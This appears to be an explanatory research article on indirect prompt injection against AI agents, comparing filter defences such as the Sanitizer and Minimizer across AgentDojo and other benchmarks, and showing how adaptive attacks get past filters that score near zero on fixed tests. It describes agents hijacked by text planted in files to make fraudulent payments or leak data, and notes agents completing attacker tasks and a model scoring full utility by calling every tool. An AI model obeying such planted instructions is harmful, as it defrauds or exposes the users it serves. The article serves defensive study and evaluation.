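# Why filters that protect AI agents score perfectly on benchmarks and can still be bypassed

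## Agents, injected instructions and the filters around them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, for example to search the web, read files, send email or make payments. Strangers write much of the text it reads, and an attacker can put instructions in that text for the agent to follow. This is called indirect prompt injection. One common defence is a filter, often called a firewall, which screens the text passing between the agent and its tools. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that stopped every attack on a standard test but let about three in ten through once the attacker adapted to it.

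### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into six steps. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to pass to it. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the text it returns, called the tool output, to the model's context (the accumulated text on which its next step depends). The loop then repeats.

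Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. In one of its banking tasks the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file named "bill-december-2023.txt". With no attacker around, the job might go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the bill. This text is trusted.
2. The agent calls a file-reading tool and passes it the file's name.
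3. The tool returns the bill, with a payee, an account number and an amount. This text is untrusted, because whoever sent the bill wrote it.
4. The agent calls the payment tool, using the account number and amount from the bill.
5. The payment tool returns a confirmation, and the agent tells the user that it has paid.

The developer's system prompt and the user's request are usually treated as trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats everything else as untrusted: web pages, emails, files, tool results, messages from other agents, and even the agent's own stored memory. The paper adds that the trusted label can also be wrong, since a user may paste in text that somebody else wrote.

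Step 4 is difficult because the agent needs the account number in the untrusted file, so it can't ignore the file. It has to use facts from the file without following instructions in it. In some jobs even this distinction is unclear, for example when a user tells an agent to follow the set-up steps in a configuration file. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and found that existing benchmarks mostly leave them out.

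### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking

Suppose the sender of the bill had added a sentence telling the agent to move money to a different account. The model would receive that sentence in the same stream of text as the user's request. Developers put separators between the system prompt, the request and the tool output, but Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes the whole context as one sequence, and can treat text from an untrusted part as if it came from a trusted one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that should be data runs as a database command.

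Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompts. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker doesn't need direct access to the system and can simply leave text where the model will later retrieve it, such as on a public web page, in an email or in a code repository. They showed that this worked against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, against code-completion tools and against applications they had built themselves. They also listed possible harms, including data theft, fraud and self-spreading messages.

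The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who had named prompt injection two years earlier, remarked that he kept seeing people use the term when they meant jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's restrictions on the model, for instance to obtain harmful information. In an indirect injection, as NIST notes, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

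A filter against indirect injections can assume that the user's request is honest, which a filter against jailbreaks cannot. It can then compare what the agent reads with that request, for example by checking whether a passage in a file has anything to do with paying the bill. Bhagwatkar and colleagues rely on this assumption and give the user's task to both of the filters they built.

### Where filters sit and what they do

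A filter can inspect text at four points in the loop. Microsoft offers filters at all four in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and OpenAI's developer guide describes similar checks on the input, the final output and around individual tool calls.

| Position | What passes through | In the bill example |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's request | "Pay this bill" |
| Tool input | The call the agent wants to make | The account number and amount |
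| Tool output | The text a tool returns | The contents of the bill |
| Final answer | The reply to the user | The message that the bill is paid |

An injection enters through a tool's output and does its damage in the agent's next tool call. A filter that checks only the user's request and the final answer therefore misses both. Microsoft labels its filters for tool calls and tool outputs as preview features, and its troubleshooting notes list leaving them off as one reason harmful content gets through.

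The simplest kind of filter is a detector, which only classifies text as safe or unsafe. One example is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the model behind an agent. In the set-up that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the detector scores each new tool output separately. If the safety score is below 0.5, the software replaces the entire output with a notice that the data was omitted. In the bill example, this keeps the money safe by removing the injection, but it also removes the account number, so the bill stays unpaid.

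Some developers use a full language model as the detector, which helps catch subtly worded injections but adds a model call to each check. *AgentSys* (2026) describes detectors that locate the suspect passage so that another component can remove only that passage. Such precision is still unusual. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences of every kind and found only six that worked on text segments or smaller units.

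A rewriting filter changes the tool output instead of only judging whether it contains an injection. The Sanitizer of Bhagwatkar and colleagues is a language model that receives the user's task, the arguments of the tool call and the raw tool output. It rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection, and the agent sees only the new version. If this works on the bill, the payee, account number and amount remain and the added sentence is gone. The Sanitizer treats every tool output as possibly hostile, so it runs after every call.

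Filters on outgoing data work at the tool input. In the same study, the Minimizer is a language model that receives the user's task, a description of the tool and the arguments the agent proposes to send, then removes private data the task doesn't need. This has to be decided case by case, because an account number is necessary for a payment tool but not for a weather service. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a more mechanical filter that compares the arguments with a library of patterns for passwords, keys and other secrets and replaces any match with a placeholder. Such filters address data theft but are much less useful against fraudulent payments, since a transfer to the wrong account need not contain anything secret.

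Developers like filters because they work with any model and require no changes to the model or the agent. A filter sits at the boundary between the agent and its tools. The main alternatives are to retrain the model or to rebuild the agent so that it can make only certain tool calls. Retraining takes considerable resources and may be impossible for a customer who reaches the model only through a company's interface. Bhagwatkar and colleagues kept the Sanitizer's instructions the same across all the models and benchmarks they tried, so a developer wouldn't need to tune it first.

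However, a filter built on a language model adds a model call at each step where it runs, and any filter can remove harmless text. *AgentSys* gives the example of ordinary third-party requests that a detector mistakes for attacks. An email that says "please reply by Friday" contains an instruction in untrusted text, but such an instruction is usually harmless.

### Three ways to score a filter

A test of a filter has to measure how often attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still does. Debenedetti and colleagues defined three metrics for this, and later studies use them with small variations.

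- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when an attack is present.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives a filtered agent 100 tasks with no attacks, and it completes 80, so benign utility is 80%. The researcher then plants an injection in each task and runs all 100 again. The agent carries out the attacker's goal in 8 cases, so the attack success rate is 8%. It completes the user's task in 70, so utility under attack is 70%.

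The number of cases in which neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted depends on how a completed task is defined. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if there are no adversarial side effects. An agent that pays the bill and also pays the attacker gets no credit, so the 8 hijacked cases cannot overlap with the 70 completed ones, which leaves 22. Bhagwatkar and colleagues define the metric more loosely, as the share of user tasks solved while an injection is present. Under that definition, some or all of the 8 could also be among the 70, and the number of cases in which neither succeeded could be anywhere from 22 to 30.

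An attack success rate means little on its own. A filter that deleted every tool output would bring the rate down to zero, but the agent could no longer do tasks that depend on those outputs, such as paying a bill. Refusals also lower the rate, because an agent that stops work as soon as it notices something odd resists the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

Benign utility and attack success rate also have different denominators. In a benchmark like AgentDojo, each attacked test case combines one user task with one attacker goal. The first version had 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals in its banking environment, which makes 144 attacked cases. Across all four environments, 97 user tasks became 629 cases. One bill-paying task can therefore count once towards benign utility and nine times towards the attack success rate.

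### Static and adaptive tests

All three metrics depend on which attacks the researcher runs. A static benchmark uses attack texts that existed before the defence was built. It takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and allows a fair comparison of two filters on the same material. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the defended system behaves. If the filter removes one wording, the attacker tries another, until something works or the budget runs out.

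In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for such a test. The attacker should target the particular defence and have plenty of computing power. They also assume that the attacker knows how the system is designed, a convention in security research that they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Some attackers can also inspect the model's internals, while others see only the scores it assigns to possible outputs, or only the final text. The attacker may be an automated search program or a person working by trial and error.

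Debenedetti and colleagues, who built the AgentDojo benchmark, had already warned in 2024 that it is "extremely easy" to build a weak defence that stops any one specific attack. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks aimed at new defences, but many of those who used it ran only the attacks that came with it. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the wider literature. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 14 used automated search to generate attack texts, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on handwritten templates. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the field mistook the ability to stop a known list of attacks for the ability to stop attackers.

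Static and adaptive tests can both report an attack success rate, but the rate means something different in each. A rate of zero on a static benchmark means that none of the texts on the list worked. A rate of 30% in an adaptive test means that in 30% of the cases, the attacker found a text that worked within the attempts allowed. More attempts can only raise that rate, because a case stays lost once the attacker has found a working text. A low rate in an adaptive test may mean that the filter is strong or only that the attacker stopped early, and readers can't tell which without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

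## Static benchmark tests: how a simple firewall scored near zero

Bhagwatkar and colleagues built two filters, which are short prompts to an ordinary language model. They simplified an earlier firewall design that used three filtering models and task-specific rules. Their version needs no training or task-specific rules, and it stopped almost all fixed attack texts.

### What each filter receives and returns

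With both filters in place, each tool call goes through five steps.

1. The agent proposes a call, such as reading the bill file, and supplies the arguments.
2. The Minimizer checks the arguments against the user's task and the tool's description, and returns a trimmed set with a short explanation.
3. The tool runs on the new arguments and never receives the originals.
4. The Sanitizer checks the tool's output against the user's task and the call that produced it. It returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the output was safe, and a cleaned copy in the original format.
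5. The agent reads only the cleaned copy, then proposes another call or finishes.

The Sanitizer is prompted to remove anything that would make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task, but to keep personal information, which the agent often needs to finish the task.

A detector would produce only the verdict in step 4. In the detector defence that Debenedetti and colleagues built into AgentDojo, the software aborts the agent when the detector flags anything, so one false alarm ends the task. The Sanitizer also gives a verdict, but the agent continues with the cleaned copy either way, so a false alarm may remove only a sentence. However, the model can drop or change a fact the agent needs when it rewrites the text.

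### The four benchmarks

AgentDojo had grown from 629 attacked cases to 949 by the time of this study. Much of the growth seems to come from *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's modified copy of the benchmark. It added attacker goals to the Workspace environment, and those goals have since become part of the original benchmark. Workspace has 40 user tasks, so eight more goals would account for the 320 added cases.

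Each environment has marked places where an attack text can go. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that these are places where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the accounts, for example whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

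For their main results, Bhagwatkar and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attack, a fixed template written to look like an important message from the user asking the agent to do the attacker's task first. Only the attacker's goal and where the text appears change from case to case. The researchers also ran a second template, which names the tools the agent should use.

The other three benchmarks work differently:

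- **Agent Security Bench** has 400 attacked cases. The agent splits each request into at least two steps and picks tools for each. The attack combines four older styles of injection in one text.
- **InjecAgent** gives the agent a single prepared tool output and checks what it does next. The attacker wants either to harm the user directly or to steal data. An "enhanced" version of each attack adds a more forceful opening. The benchmark doesn't measure utility.
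- **Tau-bench** tests how well agents handle long conversational tasks, and originally contained no attacks. The researchers added data-stealing attacks with a separate tool called DoomArena.

They used only the Sanitizer on Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, because neither gives the Minimizer any tool arguments to work on.

### Results on AgentDojo

The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The table shows its AgentDojo scores from the project website of Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

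| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| Both filters | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |
| Detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.53% | 67.25% | 27.82% |
| Delimiters around tool output | 71.66% | 55.64% | 41.65% |
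| Choosing tools in advance | 73.13% | 56.28% | 6.84% |
| MELON | 68.04% | 32.91% | 0.95% |
| CaMeL | 53.60% | 54.50% | 0.00% |

The Sanitizer alone reduced attack success from 57.69% to zero. How much it reduces benign utility is less certain, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues published two sets of figures. The project website lists a benign utility of 74.09%, a loss of about 9 points. The detailed results in the paper list 67.68%, a loss of about 15 points, along with an attack success rate of 0.02%, or about one successful attack in three full runs of the benchmark. Utility scores are also noisy. The Banking environment has only 16 user tasks, so each one changes its score by 6.25 points.

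The overall figures are also simple averages of the four environments, so Workspace counts for only a quarter of the score even though it supplies 560 of the 949 cases. Because Workspace is the hardest environment to attack, this weighting makes the undefended agent look more vulnerable. With the second template, the agent's average is 34.22%, but it would be about 23% if every case counted equally. The weighting hardly affects the Sanitizer, whose rate is close to zero in every environment.

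When attacks were present, the agent completed more of its tasks with the Sanitizer (69.15%) than without it (50.01%), because it was no longer diverted to the attacker's task. The Sanitizer therefore reduces task completion only when there is no attack. By these figures, it increases the total number of completed tasks only if at least a third of tasks contain an injection, or nearly half on the paper's less favourable figures. The case for using it depends on the harm it prevents, because one fraudulent payment can matter more than many unfinished tasks.

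The Minimizer did worse on both counts. It mainly stopped attacks that tried to send out private data, and 18.15% of attacks still succeeded. It also removed or changed arguments that the tools needed. In one travel task, the user wanted hotels in Paris and London, and the agent asked a price tool about four hotels it had found. The Minimizer replaced them with famous ones, including the Ritz Paris and the Savoy. Used alone, it cut benign utility in the Travel environment from 75.00% to 46.67%. The Sanitizer already stopped almost all attacks, so adding the Minimizer could improve security very little, and it cut overall benign utility to 58.41%.

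### How the rival defences compared

Some of the competing defenses are very simple. Repeating the user's request after each tool output did not reduce utility on AgentDojo, but more than a quarter of attacks still got through. Putting special characters around tool output and telling the model to ignore instructions inside them let 41.65% of attacks through.

Having the model choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text worked much better, with 6.84% of attacks succeeding. Debenedetti and colleagues explained that this defense suits AgentDojo because many user tasks only require reading something, while many attacks require sending or changing something. But in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack as well.

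The detector allowed 7.95% of attacks but cut benign utility in half. Debenedetti and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that it raised too many false alarms. Its score also depended on the wording of the attack, so testing a detector with one template can mislead, even when the attacks are fixed. With the second template, the undefended agent was less vulnerable (34.22%), yet the detector let more attacks through (14.00%). The Sanitizer stayed at 0.01%.

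MELON and CaMeL come closest to the Sanitizer on attack success. MELON runs the agent's steps again with the user's task hidden, to check whether something other than that task is causing its actions. CaMeL restricts what the agent can do with untrusted data. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't reproduce either system's results and copied the published figures, so these two rows are weaker evidence than the rest of the table. Published rates don't always carry over to other models. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) ran MELON on AgentDojo with three other models, and at least one attack got through in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and environment.

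### Results on the other benchmarks

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 67.50% | 16.33% | 72.83% | 64.25% |
| InjecAgent, basic | 8.30% | 0.30% | Not measured | Not measured |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | 3.80% | 0.00% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tau-bench | 56.09% | 0.00% | 51.73% | 59.09% |

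Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe these results as perfect security. In their abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, they say more carefully that the attack success rate was either 0% or the lowest among the defences compared. The latter applies to Agent Security Bench, where about one attack in six still succeeded.

The researchers attribute most of that 16.33% to how the benchmark scores attacks. It counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls the attacker's tool. Several of these tools do harmless things or return harmless-looking text, so the Sanitizer finds nothing to remove. The benchmark also adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan whether or not the agent chose it. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the score measures something other than whether the Sanitizer removes injections.

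The Sanitizer still did far better than its rivals on this benchmark. In the paper's detailed results, attacks succeeded against the rivals 66% to 74% of the time, about as often as with no defence. The summary table gives the wrong attack success rates for these rivals because it repeats their utility figures in that column.

On InjecAgent, the remaining 0.30% comes from planted requests that look like ordinary content. If the user asks to see an email about a project, a planted sentence may read like part of that email, and the Sanitizer has no policy for distinguishing the two. GPT-4o resisted most InjecAgent attacks without a defence, which left little room for any filter to improve the result. The enhanced attacks worked less often than the basic ones, and the researchers suspect that their forceful wording made them easier to detect. Older or less resistant models are a harder test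 for a filter. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B carried out 93.0% of the enhanced attacks with no defence and 1.1% with the Sanitizer.

On tau-bench, the detector had an attack success rate of 0.00%, the same as the Sanitizer, but the agent it protected completed only 6.90% of its tasks, compared with 51.73% for the undefended agent. The detector also reached zero against the enhanced attacks on InjecAgent, but that benchmark has no utility score, so it can't show whether the agent could still complete its tasks.

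On tau-bench, the agent unexpectedly completed more tasks with the Sanitizer than without it, even when there was no attack. Shorter, cleaner tool outputs may have helped it through long conversations, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

### Other models and data contamination

Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, without changing the Sanitizer's prompt. On AgentDojo's second template, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 36.32% to 0.15% for Llama, from 38.37% to 0.03% for the larger Qwen3 and from 20.96% to 0.59% for the smaller one. Benign utility fell by about 10 points for Llama, 1 point for the larger Qwen3 and 5 points for the smaller. The security result therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o, and it holds even for the smaller Qwen3, which has only 8 billion parameters.

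In another test, GPT-4o remained the agent and only the model inside the Sanitizer changed. Attack success was 0.68% with Llama and 0.62% with GPT-4 Turbo. Both rates are still low, but they are about 30 times the 0.02% measured with GPT-4o in the Sanitizer.

High scores would mean less if the models had seen the benchmarks during training, a problem known as data contamination. According to the researchers, GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and Llama's in December 2023. AgentDojo's code first appeared in February 2024 and Agent Security Bench's in October 2024, so neither model is likely to have memorised the test cases. This doesn't apply to Qwen3, which came out in 2025.

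It also leaves open whether the models' training data included attacks in the same style. Injections that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions have circulated since 2022, and Agent Security Bench includes that style in its combined attack. A model trained on similar injections can recognise a new one without having seen that exact example.

### Error rates

On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of injections and never misclassified a harmless output. An even smaller share of attacks succeeded, because a missed injection works only if the agent follows it.

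The claim of no false alarms conflicts with two examples in the same paper. In the first, the user asked the agent to pay the December bill. The file contained no injection, but the Sanitizer marked it unsafe and removed content the agent needed. Bills and many attacks both contain instructions to send money to a particular account. In the second, the tool returned the user's own account number. The Sanitizer treated the mismatch with the landlord's account number in the user's request as possible fraud and returned a blank. The prompt in these examples differs from the paper's stated Sanitizer prompt, so the examples may come from an earlier version.

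The two cases come from an analysis of why benign utility fell. The researchers found nine user tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In seven of them, the cleaned text still contained everything the agent needed, but it made a mistake anyway. They conclude that most of the loss comes from the agent's variability.

That conclusion may be too favorable to the filter. Random variation should help as often as it hurts, but the paper's detailed results show benign utility falling in all four environments, including from 92.06% to 60.32% in Slack. Rewriting could be disrupting the agent in less visible ways, perhaps by changing a message's wording or layout while keeping its facts.

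### Time and tokens

The Sanitizer slows the agent down because it writes out every tool output again. With attacks present, GPT-4o took 5,918 seconds to complete AgentDojo without a defence, 20,811 seconds with the Sanitizer (about 3.5 times as long), and 25,407 seconds with both filters. The 2.5-fold speed-up that Bhagwatkar and colleagues report is relative to CaMeL, which took 8,417 seconds on the Banking and Slack environments, compared with 3,348 for the Sanitizer.

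Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token.

| Defence | Mean input tokens per task | Mean output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,764 | 303 |
| Sanitizer | 2,036 | 1,675 |
| CaMeL | 13,463 | 1,843 |

The rise in output is expected, because the Sanitizer copies text. The fall in input is surprising, because the Sanitizer reads each tool output before the agent does, and the total includes its prompts. Part of the fall may come from later steps, since the agent rereads its whole context at each step and the cleaned tool outputs may be shorter. The Sanitizer uses less input than CaMeL and writes about the same amount.

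### Signs that the attacks were easy to recognise

To understand why the Sanitizer did so well, Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured its certainty as it wrote, using entropy and perplexity. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and entropy measures how widely these probabilities are spread. For the five most likely tokens it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is close to zero when one token is almost certain. Perplexity summarises a whole text as exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty.

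In the Slack environment, mean entropy was 0.318 for clean tool outputs and 0.321 for those with injections. Perplexity was 1.221 and 1.215, respectively, which means the model typically gave about 82% probability to the token it wrote in both cases. If the injections had been hard to tell from ordinary content, both measures might have been higher when injections were present. The researchers take how little they changed as a sign that many injections are easy to identify, for example by their special tags.

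This is weak evidence by itself. Most of the Sanitizer's output is copied text, which is easy to predict, so uncertainty about one suspicious sentence would hardly change the average. The figures would also be just as stable if the Sanitizer copied a well-disguised injection with high confidence.

Stronger evidence comes from a filter that doesn't use a language model. Lim and colleagues wrote fixed rules that find suspicious passages and replace them with a placeholder. One rule matches the formatting of AgentDojo's standard template. Their system scored zero against that template with three models in all four environments. A second component also checks where each action is going, so the result isn't due to the text rules alone. Still, when every copy of an attack has the same formatting, software can find it by the formatting alone.

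*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a third kind of filter, which reached almost the same score. A model first states what data it expects from a tool, in what format and within what limits, and the filter extracts only the data that fits. An injection could survive this step in long texts such as emails, so a second module checks whether the text triggers any tool call and removes the words responsible. Average attack success on AgentDojo was below 1% with each of three models, none of them GPT-4o.

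AgentDojo's fixed attacks can no longer show which defence is strongest when such different designs all score within a point of zero. Researchers can still use them to identify a weak defence, such as delimiters, and to compare how much each defence reduces utility and slows the agent.

The 949 cases in the main test share one template, and their number doesn't make up for the lack of variety. If 949 independent attacks all failed, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind was below about 0.3%, but here that estimate would apply only to attackers who keep using the same template.

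## Audits of the benchmarks: what the scores measured

A score also depends on how a benchmark sets up each case and judges success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues checked both and found faults in AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent. They repaired AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, then repeated their tests on the new versions.

### AgentDojo: overwritten data and strict checks

In several AgentDojo tasks, the attack text replaces information that the agent needs. In the bill-paying task, for example, the file contains the bill's title followed by the attack text, with no total or account number. In one run, the undefended agent sent the attacker a small payment and then asked the user for the details of the bill. An agent that ignored the attack would also have had to ask for them, so it too would have failed the user's task.

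The repaired version keeps the whole bill and adds the attack text below it. In the matching example, the agent still pays the attacker, but then also pays the bill.

Other tasks have checks that are too strict. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The benchmark's code checks that Alice has exactly one new message, so an agent that sends her a correct summary and a second message fails. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and they recommended judging the agent's whole sequence of actions instead.

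Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat the Slack check as an error because the user got the summary. But the extra message may be the attacker's, and AgentDojo's designers meant to give no credit when an attack also caused side effects, so this repair partly changes what the benchmark counts as success.

The table shows the effect on GPT-4o, using the template that names the tools the agent should call.

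| Measure | Original AgentDojo | Repaired AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Utility under attack, no defence | 60.87% | 72.19% |
| Utility under attack, Sanitizer | 67.99% | 72.59% |
| Attack success rate, no defence | 34.22% | 34.32% |
| Attack success rate, Sanitizer | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After the repair, the undefended agent's utility under attack rose by 11 points, and by almost 20 in Slack, while attack success hardly changed. The repair also erased the Sanitizer's apparent advantage. On the original version, the agent completed 7 points more of its attacked tasks with the Sanitizer than without it, but on the repaired version the difference is 0.4 points.

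One reason is that the undefended agent now gets more credit for user tasks it completes while also serving the attacker. In the repaired Slack environment, it completed the user's task in 84.76% of cases and the attacker's in 59.68%. These add up to 144%, so it must have done both in at least 44% of cases. The original checks missed some of these double outcomes, but their total of 126% still implies an overlap of at least 26%. In either version, high utility under attack doesn't mean the agent was safe.

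### Agent Security Bench: forced tools and easy utility scores

Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan and counts any call to it as a successful attack. In a real indirect injection, the planted text would have to lead the agent to use the tool. The repaired version lets the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that this cut attack success against an undefended agent from 73.58% to 9.25%. The starting figure seems to be a mistake, because in the paper's detailed results 73.58% is the rate for an agent protected by delimiters, while the rate for the undefended agent is 67.50%. A fall from 67.50% to 9.25% is still very large. With the Sanitizer, attack success fell from 16.33% to 2.58%, which supports the researchers' view that the benchmark caused most of the Sanitizer's apparent failures.

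They also conclude that most of the original attack success came from the forced tools. That is true for GPT-4o but not Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate fell only from 62.58% to 52.92%. A likely reason is that Llama tends to call every available tool at each step, including the attacker's.

An agent can also get a perfect utility score by calling every tool. The benchmark's tools return the same text whatever arguments the agent supplies, so the utility check only tests whether the agent called the expected tools. With no attack present, Llama scored 100% on this benchmark, compared with 62.80% on AgentDojo. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score either, so an agent can make a payment before checking the balance and still get full credit.

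The repair didn't fix this. The scores without attacks are identical in the original and repaired versions, including Llama's 100%. The paper also states that utility drops to zero whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool, but in its own results, Llama scored 96.42% on utility under attack while carrying out 62.58% of the attacks.

### InjecAgent: no utility score

InjecAgent has no utility score, so a filter that deleted every tool output would look perfect. Adding a utility score would take more than a small change, because the agent has no environment to finish a task in.

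Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench results in security evaluations. They suggest using the repaired AgentDojo with stronger attacks instead.

### Why the faults don't explain the near-zero scores

These faults distort the scores in different directions. Overwritten data makes agents look less useful under attack than they are. Forced tools make attacks look more successful and the filter look worse. Agent Security Bench's utility check makes agents look more capable than they are. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so it could overrate a filter that deletes too much. But the Sanitizer's attack success rate was also near zero on AgentDojo, which does measure utility, and it stayed at 0.01% after the repair.

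Weak, fixed attacks better explain the perfect scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept AgentDojo's environments but changed the attack texts. The detector PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, let 28.0% of the new ones through. The tasks and scoring stayed the same, so its earlier perfect score must have depended on the attack texts.

### Models that resist old attacks unaided

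A filter can also get a low attack success rate because the model behind the agent already resists the attack. Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack template against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with no defence, and the attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases. Even a filter that did nothing would therefore have a rate close to zero when tested on that model with that template.

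Other recent models behave similarly. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the same template on their own benchmark, again with no defence. It succeeded in 37.80% of cases against GPT-4o, but only 5.0% against GPT-5.1, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% against GPT-5 mini. They suspect that developers trained the newer models on well-known templates, so they used older models for most of their analysis.

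A model that resists old attack templates can still be vulnerable to other attacks. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to refine each attack over several rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 were among the more resistant models in their tests, but attacks still succeeded against each more than 20% of the time.

A model may also avoid an attack without recognising it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions. The transcripts showed that the model often put off payments with incomplete details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. Asking the user first may be a sensible safeguard in a real product, but it isn't evidence that the model can spot an injection.

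Weak models can look safe because they can't carry out the attacker's task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that only 0.54% of attacks succeeded against an undefended Qwen3 8B in AgentDojo's Workspace environment. The same model completed only 22.50% of ordinary tasks there, so lack of ability probably explains part of the low attack success rate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that AgentDojo can test whether an agent is able to carry out each attacker goal by giving it that goal as an ordinary user request.

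### AgentDyn: open-ended tasks and helpful instructions

Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. When asked to pay a bill, for example, the agent can plan the payment before it opens the file. The benchmark's tool outputs also contain few harmless instructions. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan, or by ignoring every instruction in a tool output, even if either rule would make the defence useless in practice.

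AgentDyn tests for this problem. It has 60 user tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 28 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its environment gives 560 attacked cases. Tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve about three applications. In every task, the agent has to replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For instance, a shop might tell the agent to verify the account with a code sent by email, which the agent must fetch to complete the purchase.

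The researchers tested ten defences. The table gives GPT-4o's results for eight of them.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.33% | 56.13% | 31.17% |
| Delimiters around tool output | 55.00% | 52.24% | 27.61% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.00% | 1.46% | 1.67% |
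| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped nearly all attacks, but they also stopped nearly all useful work because they flagged helpful instructions as injections. In an earlier test on AgentDojo by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, an agent with a ProtectAI detector still completed 41.49% of its tasks. Prompt Guard 2 rarely interfered when there was no attack, but when it detected one, the agent lost the whole tool output. It also missed enough attacks that 27.15% succeeded.

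Defences that chose tools in advance often ruled out ones that the agent later needed. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any untrusted text, so it couldn't handle tasks that change along the way. DRIFT also plans in advance but can approve later changes, and it kept more than half of the undefended agent's benign utility. Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama that its developers trained to ignore injections, had the best balance of utility and security. It completed 55.00% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, and 8.98% of attacks succeeded.

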